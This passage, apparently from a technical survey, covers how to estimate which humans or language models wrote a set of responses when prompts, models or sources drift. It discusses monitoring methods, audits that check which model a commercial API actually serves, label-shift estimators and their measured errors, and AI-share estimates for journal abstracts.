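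The method, PPRM, raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it.

In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, answered benchmark questions, and harder questions began at step 200. Each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The time to alarm depended on the judge:

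| Judging model | Average step of the alarm |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 |

Observed false alarms stayed below the 15% target. The gain of about 30 steps is modest, and the monitor still took more than 200 steps to detect a harmful change. But in a related image experiment, a method that used no true labels failed to raise any alarm during the test. The language-model experiment changed the questions but kept the same answering model, so it doesn't measure how quickly PPRM would detect a shift in response sources.

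### Testing which model an API serves

Tests of commercial APIs give more direct evidence of changes in source. An API may send some requests to a different or faulty version of a model without notifying its users. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of August 31.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares an API's responses with a reference model's responses to the same prompts. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and watermarking. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024. Partial substitution is harder to detect. In an experiment in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), this kind of test did no better than chance with 20% substitution.

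*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual responses that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for differences that affect all responses, such as temperature, then counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests and 10% of responses substituted, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints.

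The test also fails in the same two ways as the source-classifier test. In 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with longer ones, it flagged an endpoint that added its own system prompt. But with longer responses, it detected one deployment of an older Qwen release at most 7% of the time, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) also estimates the share of responses that come from a substitute model. Its method, IRIS, repeatedly asks an endpoint for random numbers or strings and counts the answers that look unusual for the claimed model. It then applies the two-class correction used in epidemiology, treating the claimed model's rate of unusual answers as the false positive rate and the substitute model's rate as the true positive rate.

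IRIS was tested on mixtures simulated from the answers of 17 commercial models. With 30% substitution and 80 queries, it averaged 85% power on the 218 of 272 model pairs it could separate well enough. Its false-alarm rate was 1.7%, and its estimated shares were off by about four percentage points. For an unknown substitute, the correction gives only a lower bound on the substitute's share, because the developer must assume that all of its answers would look unusual.

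Detection can take far fewer queries when the substitute model gives distinctive answers. If half of the substitute's answers are ones the claimed model would almost never give, 65 queries have an 80% chance of catching at least one such answer when the substitute handles 5% of queries. At 10%, 33 queries are enough. Halving the substitute's share doubles the number of queries needed in this case, but quadruples it when the two models' answers overlap heavily.

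Other tests make frequent checks cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change to the model can alter which one it outputs. This costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that use only the output text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) requests a single token and tracks its log probability, which can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Neither method estimates source proportions, but a developer who can query the models behind a deployment could use either method to learn when to collect new labelled responses and remeasure the confusion matrix.

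## How the estimate goes wrong when a source's own responses change

Confusion-matrix inversion and EM both rely on the invariance assumption. When it is false, either method can return shares that look precise and plausible but are wrong.

### What can change

Since x consists of a prompt u and a response y, the distribution for each source is a product of two factors:

p(x | s) = p(u | s) p(y | u, s)

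Invariance fails if either factor changes: the prompts that the source receives or its responses to them.

A source's prompts change when it gains different users or when its users take up new topics. Routing coding questions to model B also changes the prompts that sources receive, even if users overall ask the same questions as before. The topic then affects both which model responds and what the text looks like. Lipton and colleagues point out that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable influences both the class and the data.

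A source's responses can change while its user prompts stay the same. A developer may change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to ask for shorter answers or no bulleted lists. A company may update a model without changing its name. A model still being trained against the reward model changes at every training step, moving towards responses the reward model scores highly, so labelled responses from the start of the run soon go out of date.

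These changes often coincide with a change in the proportions. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19. The share of people testing positive changed during the epidemic, but so did the treatments, the ages of those infected and the virus itself. Similarly, launching a new model version can move traffic between models and change who uses each one.

### Evidence that prompts drift

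In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much real users' prompts vary. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts, each the opening message of an English WildChat conversation with an OpenAI model between April 2023 and May 2024. They scored similarity with MAUVE, which groups texts by their embeddings and checks whether two samples fall into the groups equally often. A score near 1 means the samples are very similar.

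| Prompts compared | Average MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Random samples of all prompts | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users, divided by when they joined and how much they used the service | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later prompts | 0.54 |
| Different cities or states | 0.05 |

Samples taken further apart in time differed more. In a small set that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, later prompts were longer and contained more explicit formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused the same template. The score for places may exaggerate the difference in what people ask about. One of the Paris prompts printed in the study is in French, although the data were supposed to be in English, so language probably accounts for some of the difference.

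This kind of drift can change a source classifier's error rate, as it did for the four small chat models. But all the WildChat prompts went to one company's models, so the study doesn't show how the prompts sent to competing sources become different over time.

EM with well-calibrated probabilities can still work if the prompts drift in the same way for every source. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) studies this weaker assumption, in which the density of every class changes by a common factor. The assumption holds if prompts are assigned to models at random, but not if a new group of users all choose model B.

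### The error from an outdated confusion matrix

Let M be the confusion matrix measured on labelled responses and M + D the one that holds in deployment. Each entry of D is a change in the rate at which the classifier gives some answer for some source. The counted shares are c = (M + D)q, but the developer still inverts M and gets

M⁻¹c = M⁻¹(M + D)q = q + M⁻¹Dq.

The error is M⁻¹Dq, which doesn't depend on the number of responses. Each source's change counts in proportion to its deployment share, so a source that writes 1% of the responses can change a great deal without adding much error. A classifier that separates the sources poorly makes the error larger, just as it magnifies sampling error. If a source writes half of the responses and the classifier's recognition rate for it falls by two points, the estimated share falls by 1.0 point with the 99.3% classifier from the earlier examples,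 but by 3.8 points with the 63.1% classifier.

In the example with three sources, the classifier correctly labeled 80% of model B's responses and assigned 18% to model A. Suppose it now labels only 60% correctly and assigns 38% to model A. Because model B produces half of all responses, this moves 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points of all responses from model B's count to model A's.

| | Human | Model A | Model B |
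|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Counted share before the change | 20.2% | 34.0% | 45.8% |
| Counted share after the change | 20.2% | 44.0% | 35.8% |
| Corrected share, using the old matrix | 19.6% | 46.1% | 34.3% |

The corrected shares are less accurate than the raw counts for all three sources. In the old matrix, the classifier misses a fifth of model A's responses, so the correction scales up model A's count, which is already too high. The correction turns the 10 misplaced points into errors of 16.1 points for model A and −15.7 points for model B.

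With 1,000 deployment responses, the estimate of model A's share has a standard error of 2.4 points. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about 41% to 51%, far above the true 30%. The rest of the output looks normal too. No share is negative, which would have been a warning, and the shares fit the counts exactly, as they always do when there are as many equations as unknowns and the matrix has an inverse.

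If the true shares had stayed at their training values, the same change would have shifted about six points of estimated share from model B to model A.

Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when label shift doesn't hold, which is reasonable for small changes. With this matrix, if d percentage points of all responses move from one answer to another, any estimated share changes by at most about 1.6d points. If the recognition rate for model B fell by one point instead of 20, the largest error would be about 0.8 points, well below the sampling error with 1,000 responses.

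It is much harder to know that a change is small. *RLSbench* defines *relaxed label shift* as a setting where the class proportions can change freely but the distribution within each class moves by at most a small distance ε. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is hard to check on finite samples when ε is small.

### Checks that need no labels

According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), assumptions such as label shift cannot be verified without labels from the new data. Unlabelled responses can still show that the label shift assumption is false if the developer takes more measurements than the inversion uses.

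One way to do this is to measure more features than there are sources. Suppose 10% of human responses, 30% of model A's and 60% of model B's contain a bulleted list. The estimates from the broken example imply that 0.196 × 10 + 0.461 × 30 + 0.343 × 60 = 36.4% of deployment responses should contain one. If model B still uses lists as often as before, the real figure is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 41%. If the old rates are known accurately, this gap is more than three times its standard error with 2,000 responses. The classifier's confidence, response length or a second classifier's answers could be used instead of bulleted lists.

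This check fails if the changed source comes to resemble another source in every measured feature. In the example, model B's new pattern of classifier answers is close to what we would see if about a third of its responses had become just like model A's. If its use of lists had also fallen from 60% to 50%, the deployment figure would be 36%, and the check would not detect the change. This could happen if model B's developer trained it on model A's outputs. If some of model B's responses follow model A's distribution, no test on unlabelled text can show which model wrote them.

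A more general version, which Lipton and colleagues describe in an appendix, compares whole distributions. The developer weights each labelled response by the estimated importance weight of its source, so that the labelled data imitate the estimated deployment mixture. If label shift holds, the weighted responses should look like the real deployment responses. The measure of the difference is

‖ (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(sᵢ) k(φ(xᵢ), ·) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(φ(x′ⱼ), ·) ‖²

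where xᵢ are the n labelled responses, x′ⱼ are the m deployment responses, φ turns a response into a list of features, and k measures the similarity of two such lists. The computation needs only average similarities. It adds the weighted average similarity among the labelled responses to the average among the deployment responses, then subtracts twice the weighted average between the two sets.

The result should be about as large as chance would produce, given the sample sizes and the error in the weights. A developer can find that size by mixing held-out labelled responses in the estimated proportions to build artificial deployments, then repeating the whole procedure on them.

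The choice of φ determines what the test can detect. If φ contains only the source that the classifier predicts, the difference is always zero, because the inversion sets the weights to match those same predictions. A general text embedding contains much more information, but tests on many features need more data to detect a given change.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to medical scans in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. When new scans differ significantly from the reference set, the researchers estimate the new share of patients with the disease and resample the reference set to match it. If the image features no longer differ significantly, they attribute the shift to prevalence alone. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the researchers compare the diagnostic model's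 outputs before and after resampling to judge whether prevalence changed as well.

In their experiments, the choice of features affected which changes the tests detected. Tests on the diagnostic model's outputs were better at detecting changes in prevalence, but they caught fewer than 5% of changes in the sex ratio of chest X-ray patients. When 250 mammogram exams came from a different mix of scanners, the output test detected the change 25% of the time, while tests on features from trained image encoders detected it at least 80% of the time.

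A change that leaves the source classifier's outputs unchanged doesn't bias the estimated proportions, because D is then zero. It could still make the reward model less accurate, for example if model B began to make more factual mistakes in the same style. Conversely, a test on rich features can flag a new topic that has no effect on the classifier's mistakes. With few responses, the test may also miss a real change, and the procedure would then wrongly attribute the whole shift to the proportions.

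### A small labelled audit

The most direct check is to identify the true source of some deployment responses, for example from server logs, and measure the classifier's error rates again on those responses. If the recognition rate for model B has fallen from 80% to 60%, 100 responses from model B are enough to show it clearly, because the standard error is about 4.9 points. A fall to 78% would bias model B's estimated share by about 1.6 points, but detecting it with 80% power takes about 3,200 labelled responses from model B alone.

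Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, developed a broader test, DetectShift, that looks for any change in the responses from each source. It trains a classifier to tell old labelled examples from new ones, using both the text and its source. From this classifier's probabilities it estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence is an exact sum:

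KL(x, s) = KL(s) + KL(x | s)

The left side measures the total change, KL(s) measures the change in the proportions of sources, and KL(x | s) measures the average change within sources. DetectShift estimates the first two and subtracts to get the change within sources, which should be zero under label shift.

To test whether that part is larger than chance would produce, DetectShift shuffles the "old" and "new" tags among responses from the same source and recalculates the part many times. If nothing has changed within the sources, the tags are interchangeable, and the original value should be no more extreme than the shuffled ones. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level even in small samples. When labelled deployment responses are scarce, Polo and colleagues suggest training a classifier on unlabelled data to tell old text from new, then using its single output in place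 of the full text.

An audit covers only the responses that the developer can label. Server logs may let the developer label every response that came directly from the company's own models, but none that users pasted in or edited elsewhere. An audit also goes out of date with the next model update.

### Splitting sources by prompt type

When a change in prompts causes the error, a developer can often prevent it, because the prompts are visible. Suppose model B in the broken example never changed and only its prompts did. The classifier recognizes 90% of model B's answers to ordinary questions but only 40% of its responses to rewriting tasks, and it assigns 58% of those rewriting responses to model A. Rewriting made up 20% of model B's prompts in the labelled data, so the recognition rate was 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. In deployment, rewriting makes up 60% of the prompts, so the rate falls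 to 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60%.

The remedy is to measure a separate confusion matrix for each type of prompt, estimate the shares within each type, and combine them. Suppose that 20% of the prompts for humans and for model A are still rewriting tasks, and that the classifier's error rates for those two sources are the same on both types. The results are then:

| | Questions: counted | Questions: corrected | Rewriting: counted | Rewriting: corrected | Combined |
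|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.3% | 26.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Model A | 36.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Model B | 37.7% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

Questions make up 60% of responses and rewriting tasks 40%, so model B's combined share is 0.6 × 33.3 + 0.4 × 75 = 50%, which is correct. The change in model B's prompts now appears as a larger share of the rewriting tasks, which label-shift methods can estimate. The estimate is noisier because the classifier separates models A and B poorly on rewriting. With 1,000 responses, model B's share has a standard error of about 4.2 points, compared with 2.4 points in the original example. This increase is small compared with the error of almost 16 points that estimating each task separately removes.

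*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent assumption for images. It requires invariance only within each combination of a label and a visible background, such as a waterbird photographed over land. The method also works when the labelled data lack one combination. The counterpart for response sources would be a model with no coding answers among its labelled responses, when the other source has some.

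Ying and colleagues can find the share of the missing combination only if some images could belong to the other label on the same background but never to the missing combination. On a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs, their method was more accurate in most settings than simpler methods that ignored the missing combination, but it sometimes did worse when another combination was also very rare.

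Splitting the data by prompt type doesn't help with a silent model update or a new system prompt, since these change the responses within every type. It also fails if the prompts within a type change, such as when rewriting tasks move from emails to legal contracts. A completely new type of prompt is also a problem, just as Ying and colleagues' method does not cover a background that is absent from the labelled data. Using narrower types reduces the risk of hidden changes but leaves fewer labelled responses for each matrix.

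### Sources missing from the labelled data

An unseen source causes a similar error even if every known source writes as before. Suppose it produces a share α of the responses, and let v list how often the classifier assigns its responses to each known source. The counted shares are then Mq + αv, where the known shares in q add up to 1 − α. Inverting M gives the estimate q + αM⁻¹v. If the classifier assigns the unseen source's responses at the same rates as model A's, the estimate adds all of α to model A's share.

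If the developer uses maximum likelihood, a small unseen share does limited damage to the estimated proportions of the known sources. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that this damage depends on the size of the unseen share, whatever its responses look like. The result doesn't provide an estimate of the unseen share.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) shows that this share can't be found in general, because the new source could write some responses just like model A's, and no one could tell from the data which of those came from model A. The paper also shows that either of two conditions is enough to find it. Under *strong positivity*, each known source has some responses that no other source, including the new one, would ever write. Under *separability*, the new source never writes anything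 that a known source might write, and the known sources can still be told apart from one another.

Strong positivity allows a simple estimate of each known source's share. If 5% of model A's labelled responses contain a phrase that only model A uses, and 1% of deployment responses contain it, model A's share is 1% / 5% = 20%. Doing the same for every known source and subtracting the total from 100% gives the new source's share. But the errors add up across sources. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the estimate of the new class's share was off by 29.8 percentage points.

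Their own method, PULSE, uses these individual estimates only to find the known classes' proportions relative to one another. Applied to response sources, it would work as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the known sources, and use the responses on which it is most confident to estimate their relative shares.
2. Resample the labelled responses to match those shares. Under label shift, the deployment data are now a mixture of this resampled set and the new source.
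3. Train a second classifier to separate the resampled set from the deployment data. In each round, estimate the new source's share and leave out the deployment responses that look most like known sources, so that the classifier doesn't learn to call them new.

On seven datasets of images, text and biological data, PULSE's average error in estimating the new class's share ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 points. The largest error was on CIFAR-100, where a simpler classifier trained to separate old data from new had an error of 4.6 points. On the text dataset, which consists of newsgroup posts, PULSE's error was 6.1 points. The new classes in these tests made up at least 22% of the data, so errors of this size would be a bigger problem for a new model that had just reached 5% of traffic. PULSE also requires the first classifier's most confident predictions to be almost always right, which is unlikely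 for two versions of the same model.

*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) studies the same problem when the number of labelled examples from each known class is fixed in advance, as in the balanced samples researchers usually collect for source classifiers.

These methods become less reliable if the known sources' own responses also change. In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove that strong positivity is then no longer enough. For any algorithm, there are cases where strong positivity holds and a perfect classifier exists, but the algorithm does no better than chance.

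They therefore rely on separability, and also require that the known classes produce nothing in deployment that they could not have produced in the labelled data. Their method, CoLOR, looks for a detector that flags as many deployment examples as possible as new while flagging fewer than 1% of the labelled ones. They tested it on photographs in which outdoor scenes were new and the mix of known indoor scenes had changed. Among other things, they measured how often a detector ranks a random new example above a random known one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The change in the known scenes lowered this figure from 82% to 73% for PULSE, and from almost 100% to 98% for CoLOR. On product reviews, where the known classes also changed, CoLOR reached 79% and PULSE 63%, so neither would reliably identify individual responses from a new source.

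CoLOR's assumptions can still hold if model B receives more rewriting tasks, as long as the labelled data include some, but they fail if an update gives model B a style it never had before. The detector could flag responses in that style as coming from a new source, and the developer couldn't tell from the unlabelled text alone whether a new model had been added or an old one had changed. In both cases, the developer needs labelled examples of the new responses before trusting the estimates again.

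## Experiments on estimators when the assumption fails

The formula for an outdated confusion matrix gives the error only if the developer knows how the classifier's error rates have changed. To see how large the errors get on real data, researchers have hidden the labels of data whose classes had changed, run the estimators, and compared the estimates with the truth. The experiments use product reviews, images, medical and census records, and scientific abstracts, but not preference responses.

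### Six estimators on product reviews

González and colleagues used six estimators to find the share of positive reviews among Amazon reviews of books and electronics. Reviews with four or five stars counted as positive and those with one or two as negative. Every estimator relied on a logistic regression classifier with weighted word counts as input. They trained each classifier on 5,000 reviews and used test samples of 500. They repeated every setting with ten training sets and 50 test samples per training set.

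Two of the six estimators make no correction: classify and count, and a plain average of the classifier's probabilities. Inversion, its soft version, and EM are the three familiar ones. The sixth, DyS, makes a histogram of the classifier's probabilities for each class and finds the mix of the two histograms that best matches the new data.

González and colleagues created label shift by changing only the share of positive reviews, and covariate shift by changing the product category. People praise novels and headphones in different words, so a change of category alters the typical positive review but not how a reader would judge any given review. The table shows the mean error in percentage points. In every column except label shift, half of the reviews were positive in both training and testing.

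| Estimator | No shift | Label shift of 50 points | Trained on books, tested on electronics | Trained on electronics, tested on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 1.4 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Average probability | 0.9 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Inversion | 1.8 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| Soft inversion | 1.6 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| DyS | 1.7 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| EM | 1.5 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 20.0 |

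EM was the best method under label shift, but its error rose from 1.5 points to 11.5 or 20.0 when the category changed completely. Under label shift, ordinary inversion did worse than the soft version, mainly because of a few extreme failures. These occurred when only 2% of the training reviews belonged to one class, which is too few to measure that class's error rate well. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the denominator of the correction was below 0.05.

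The average probability did best in the last two columns, but the test favours it because the true share was the same as in training. An estimator that ignored the new reviews and always answered 50% would have made no error. The uncorrected methods tend to stay near the training share, so they are more accurate when the share hasn't moved than when it has. González and colleagues recommend the average probability only when the class shares are unlikely to change much, a situation they consider uninteresting in practice.

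The corrections did much better when the category and the class shares both changed. In one set of tests, the share of book reviews changed by 50 points and the positive share went from 50% to either 25% or 75%. EM's error was 2.2 to 3.1 points, compared with 7.0 to 9.7 for classify and count. When the category changed completely and the positive share went from 25% to 75% or the reverse, EM had the smallest error in three of the four tests. But its errors across all four ranged from 8.4 to 20.7 points.

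### Why uncorrected counting sometimes wins

A complete change of category sometimes made classify and count more accurate. The next table shows its mean error in percentage points for classifiers trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The last three columns are for classifiers trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews.

| True positive share | Classify and count, no category change | Classify and count, new category | Inversion, new category | EM, new category |
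|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

A drop in the share of positive reviews that the classifier recognized can account for most of this pattern. Without a category change, the errors of about seven points in the first and last rows imply that the classifier recognized about 85% of positive reviews and wrongly flagged about 15% of negative ones. The errors on books fit rates of about 65% and 14%, respectively.

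With a true share of 25%, such a classifier would count 0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 14 = 26.8% of the book reviews as positive. This is nearly right because the negative reviews it wrongly flags nearly offset the positive ones it misses. Inversion with the old rates would turn this count into (26.8 − 15) / (85 − 15) = 16.8%, about 8 points too low. The same calculation gives errors of 15 and 22 points for true shares of 50% and 75%, close to the measured 14.7 and 22.5. At 75%, the count is also far off, because both of its biases lower it.

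González and colleagues found a similar effect with *local covariate shift*, where the categories were hidden subgroups of each class. In the training data, two thirds of the positive reviews were about books. They then changed the overall share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive book reviews, so the make-up of the positive class changed with its size. The corrected estimators became less accurate than under pure label shift, while both uncorrected ones became more accurate.

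An invented example shows how the correction can increase the error. Suppose a classifier recognizes 95% of positive book reviews and 65% of positive electronics reviews, which averages 85% in the training data, and wrongly labels 15% of negative reviews as positive. If all the positive book reviews disappear, the true positive share falls to 25%, and the classifier recognizes only 65% of the remaining positive reviews. It then labels 0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 15 = 27.5% of all reviews as positive. The correction changes this to (27.5 − 15) / (85 − 15) = 17.9%, which is off by about 7 points, compared with 2.5 points without the correction. Merging two versions of a model into one source creates the same problem.

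A developer can't rely on these errors cancelling, because that depends on the true share and on which error rate changed, and both are unknown.

To test concept shift, González and colleagues changed the number of stars that made a review positive, using equal numbers of reviews with each rating. If three or more stars count as positive, 60% of the reviews are positive. If the cutoff then rises to four, the true share falls to 40%, but the text of the reviews does not change, so an estimator that uses only the text will still give about 60%. All six methods became less accurate as the two cutoffs moved further apart, and no better algorithm could have prevented this. In some tests, the change in cutoff happened to offset the bias of the average probability, which again made an uncorrected method look accurate.

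This kind of failure is unlikely for response sources, because which model wrote a response is a matter of fact. It matters more when the class is a verdict or whether a response breaks a rule.

### Choosing an estimator for the type of shift

These results suggest averaging the probabilities under covariate shift and using EM under label shift. But González and colleagues point out that there is no general, reliable way to identify the type of shift. Averaging also requires probabilities that are calibrated on the new data. In the books and electronics example, the probabilities weren't calibrated, and the error was still 5.5 to 6.5 points.

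Recalibrating the classifier for the new data is no easier than estimating the class shares. Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfect solution to any one of the three problems in the title would also solve the other two. For example, if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated on the deployment data, their average gives the class shares, and the average confidence in its predictions gives its accuracy. Calibration methods for unlabelled data therefore need their own assumptions about the shift. Some assume label shift and others covariate shift.

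Likelihood methods can nevertheless do well under covariate shift. LeQua2024, a competition for estimating class shares, had three tasks with label shift and one with covariate shift. Lotz and Bunse, who maximized a likelihood with a regularization penalty, won the covariate-shift task and placed in the top three in all four. The rankings don't show how large the errors were, but they suggest that EM's poor results on a new product category may not extend to every likelihood method.

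### Tests on 14 datasets

For *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues used both natural and artificial changes in data. Their 14 datasets include tumour scans from different hospitals, satellite images from different years, online comments on different articles, and patient records from successive years. These gave 56 pairs of old and new data in which the examples within each class might differ. Since the class shares barely changed in most of the pairs, the researchers resampled the new data to create five levels of change in the shares, from none to severe. Two random draws at each level brought the total to 560 pairs.

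Garg and colleagues estimated the new class shares with EM, with the regularized inversion method RLLS, and with the average probability. No method was best throughout. They report a trade-off between the average and the two corrected estimators that depends on how much the shares changed. Their tests of reweighting, which adjusts a classifier to the estimated shares, suggest that the corrected estimators are the better choice when the change is large. Reweighting with the RLLS estimates clearly improved accuracy when the shares had changed a lot. When they had changed little or not at all, it usually made no difference and slightly harmed some classifiers. This fits the results on product reviews, where the corrections helped most when the class shares had changed.

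The estimates were useful even though label shift didn't strictly hold. On the comments dataset, where the task was to detect toxicity, reweighting raised an ordinary classifier's average accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1%. But this gain doesn't prove that the estimated shares are accurate, because a rough estimate can still improve the classifier's predictions.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether a better classifier would give better estimates of the shares. They used *domain adaptation* methods, which train a classifier on labelled old data and unlabelled new data together. Several of these methods did worse than ordinary training when the class shares had changed severely, partly because they are designed to make the two datasets look alike even when their class shares differ. Balancing the classes first, using the classifier's guesses as labels for the new data, made these methods more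 accurate.

With this addition, the adapted classifiers generally gave better estimates of the class shares for images, and for tabular data when the shares had changed a lot. For text, the ordinary classifier did as well or slightly better. This result comes from a single text dataset, so it is weak evidence about source classifiers, but it gives no reason to expect adaptation to fix them.

### Allowing a few features to change

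Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, replace the label-shift assumption with a weaker one that they call *sparse joint shift*. They divide the features of each example into a small set z, which may change along with the class, and the remaining features r. The assumption is

q(r | z, s) = p(r | z, s),

where s is the class. The joint distribution of z and s can change in any way. If z is empty, this is label shift.

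For response sources, z could be the type of prompt. A developer who measures a separate confusion matrix for each prompt type already makes this assumption, but has to guess that prompt type is the feature that matters. Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, finds the feature from the data.

The method gives each labelled example a weight that depends on both z and s. The version for discrete features works as follows:

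1. Pick a candidate set of features for z.
2. Find the weights that make the labelled data match the new data as closely as possible, comparing combinations of features and the classifier's predictions.
3. Repeat for every candidate set of the same size, and keep the one with the closest match.

The answer is unique if, for every rival candidate, the features outside both that candidate and the true z still distinguish the classes. This limits z to at most half of the features. Under a similar condition on the classifier's predictions, Chen and colleagues prove that SEES finds the right features with high probability if the samples are large enough, and that the error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

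One experiment used records of COVID-19 tests. In the labelled data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. Resampling the new data raised the rate to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. SEES correctly identified age as the feature that had changed. A classifier trained on the labelled data lost 15.5 percentage points of accuracy on the new data. SEES estimated a loss of 16.7 points, BBSE estimated 26.3, and KLIEP, a method for covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

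The mean squared error in the weights was 0.002 for SEES and 0.144 for BBSE, but this comparison may understate how well BBSE estimated class shares. The true weight of a positive test was 80/40 = 2 for older people and 50/40 = 1.25 for younger people, but BBSE must give both groups the same weight. With equal numbers in each age group, this alone causes a mean squared error of about 0.1, even if BBSE estimates the overall share of positive tests perfectly.

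Chen and colleagues also tested three datasets with real changes between US states or between years. The table shows the typical error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points. One version of SEES is for continuous features and the other is for discrete features.

| Dataset | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
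| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version of SEES was best on all three datasets, while the discrete version was slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance data. Both were slightly worse than BBSE under pure label shift, where their extra flexibility isn't needed. SEES became less accurate as more features changed at once.

These datasets are tables with named columns such as age and marital status. A text embedding has hundreds or thousands of features with no clear meaning, and a model update may change most of them. A developer would probably have to supply a short list of features, such as prompt type, language and conversation length, and SEES could then find only changes involving a listed feature.

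### Guarantees for small violations anywhere

Lecestre takes a different approach and limits the size of the violation instead of its location. The robust estimators in this analysis turn out to include ordinary maximum likelihood, so a developer who already uses EM needs no new algorithm. Suppose a share λ of the deployment responses comes from outside the known sources. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the known sources, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ

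C × (total error)² ≤ λ + (k log(m/k) + t) / m,

where the total error is the sum of the absolute errors in the known sources' shares, after rescaling them to add up to 1. There are k known sources and m deployment responses. The constant C is smaller when the sources are more alike, so the same contamination can then do more damage.

With three sources, 1,000 responses and 95% probability, the second term on the right is about 0.02, so contamination well below 2% hardly changes the bound. With 100,000 responses that term falls to about 0.0003, so even 0.1% contamination matters more than sampling error. A larger sample lowers the bound, but a violation of any given size then makes up a larger share of it.

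Lecestre proves a similar result for changes within the known sources when the developer models each source's text directly, as in the word-frequency method. This result replaces λ with the largest squared Hellinger distance between a source's assumed distribution and its true one. The squared distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a model starts writing 20% of its responses in a style it never used before, and is otherwise unchanged, the squared distance is 1 − √0.8, or about 0.11, which is five times the sampling term with 1,000 responses.

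The bound is therefore useful when a few responses are odd or the style changes slightly, but it is of little use when most of a source's text changes, as in the switch from electronics to books. To get an interval for the shares from it, a developer also needs values for C and for either λ or the Hellinger distance.

### Reference texts for AI-written papers

In a study of AI use in scientific writing, *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) applied the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues to journal abstracts and tested how much the estimated AI share depends on the reference texts. They divided papers into 234 groups by country and field, took up to 2,000 abstracts from 2020 in each group, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them. They then estimated the AI share once with human and AI word frequencies pooled across all groups and once with each group's own frequencies.

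Wu and Yao first tested both estimators on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, when the true share should have been close to zero. With the pooled frequencies, the estimates for the larger groups averaged 4.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. The estimates averaged about 9% for the United States but at most 1% for Russia, and ranged by field from below 1% in mathematics and physics to 17% in economics and management. This pattern disappeared when Wu and Yao randomly reassigned papers to groups, which shows that it came from real differences in how the groups write.

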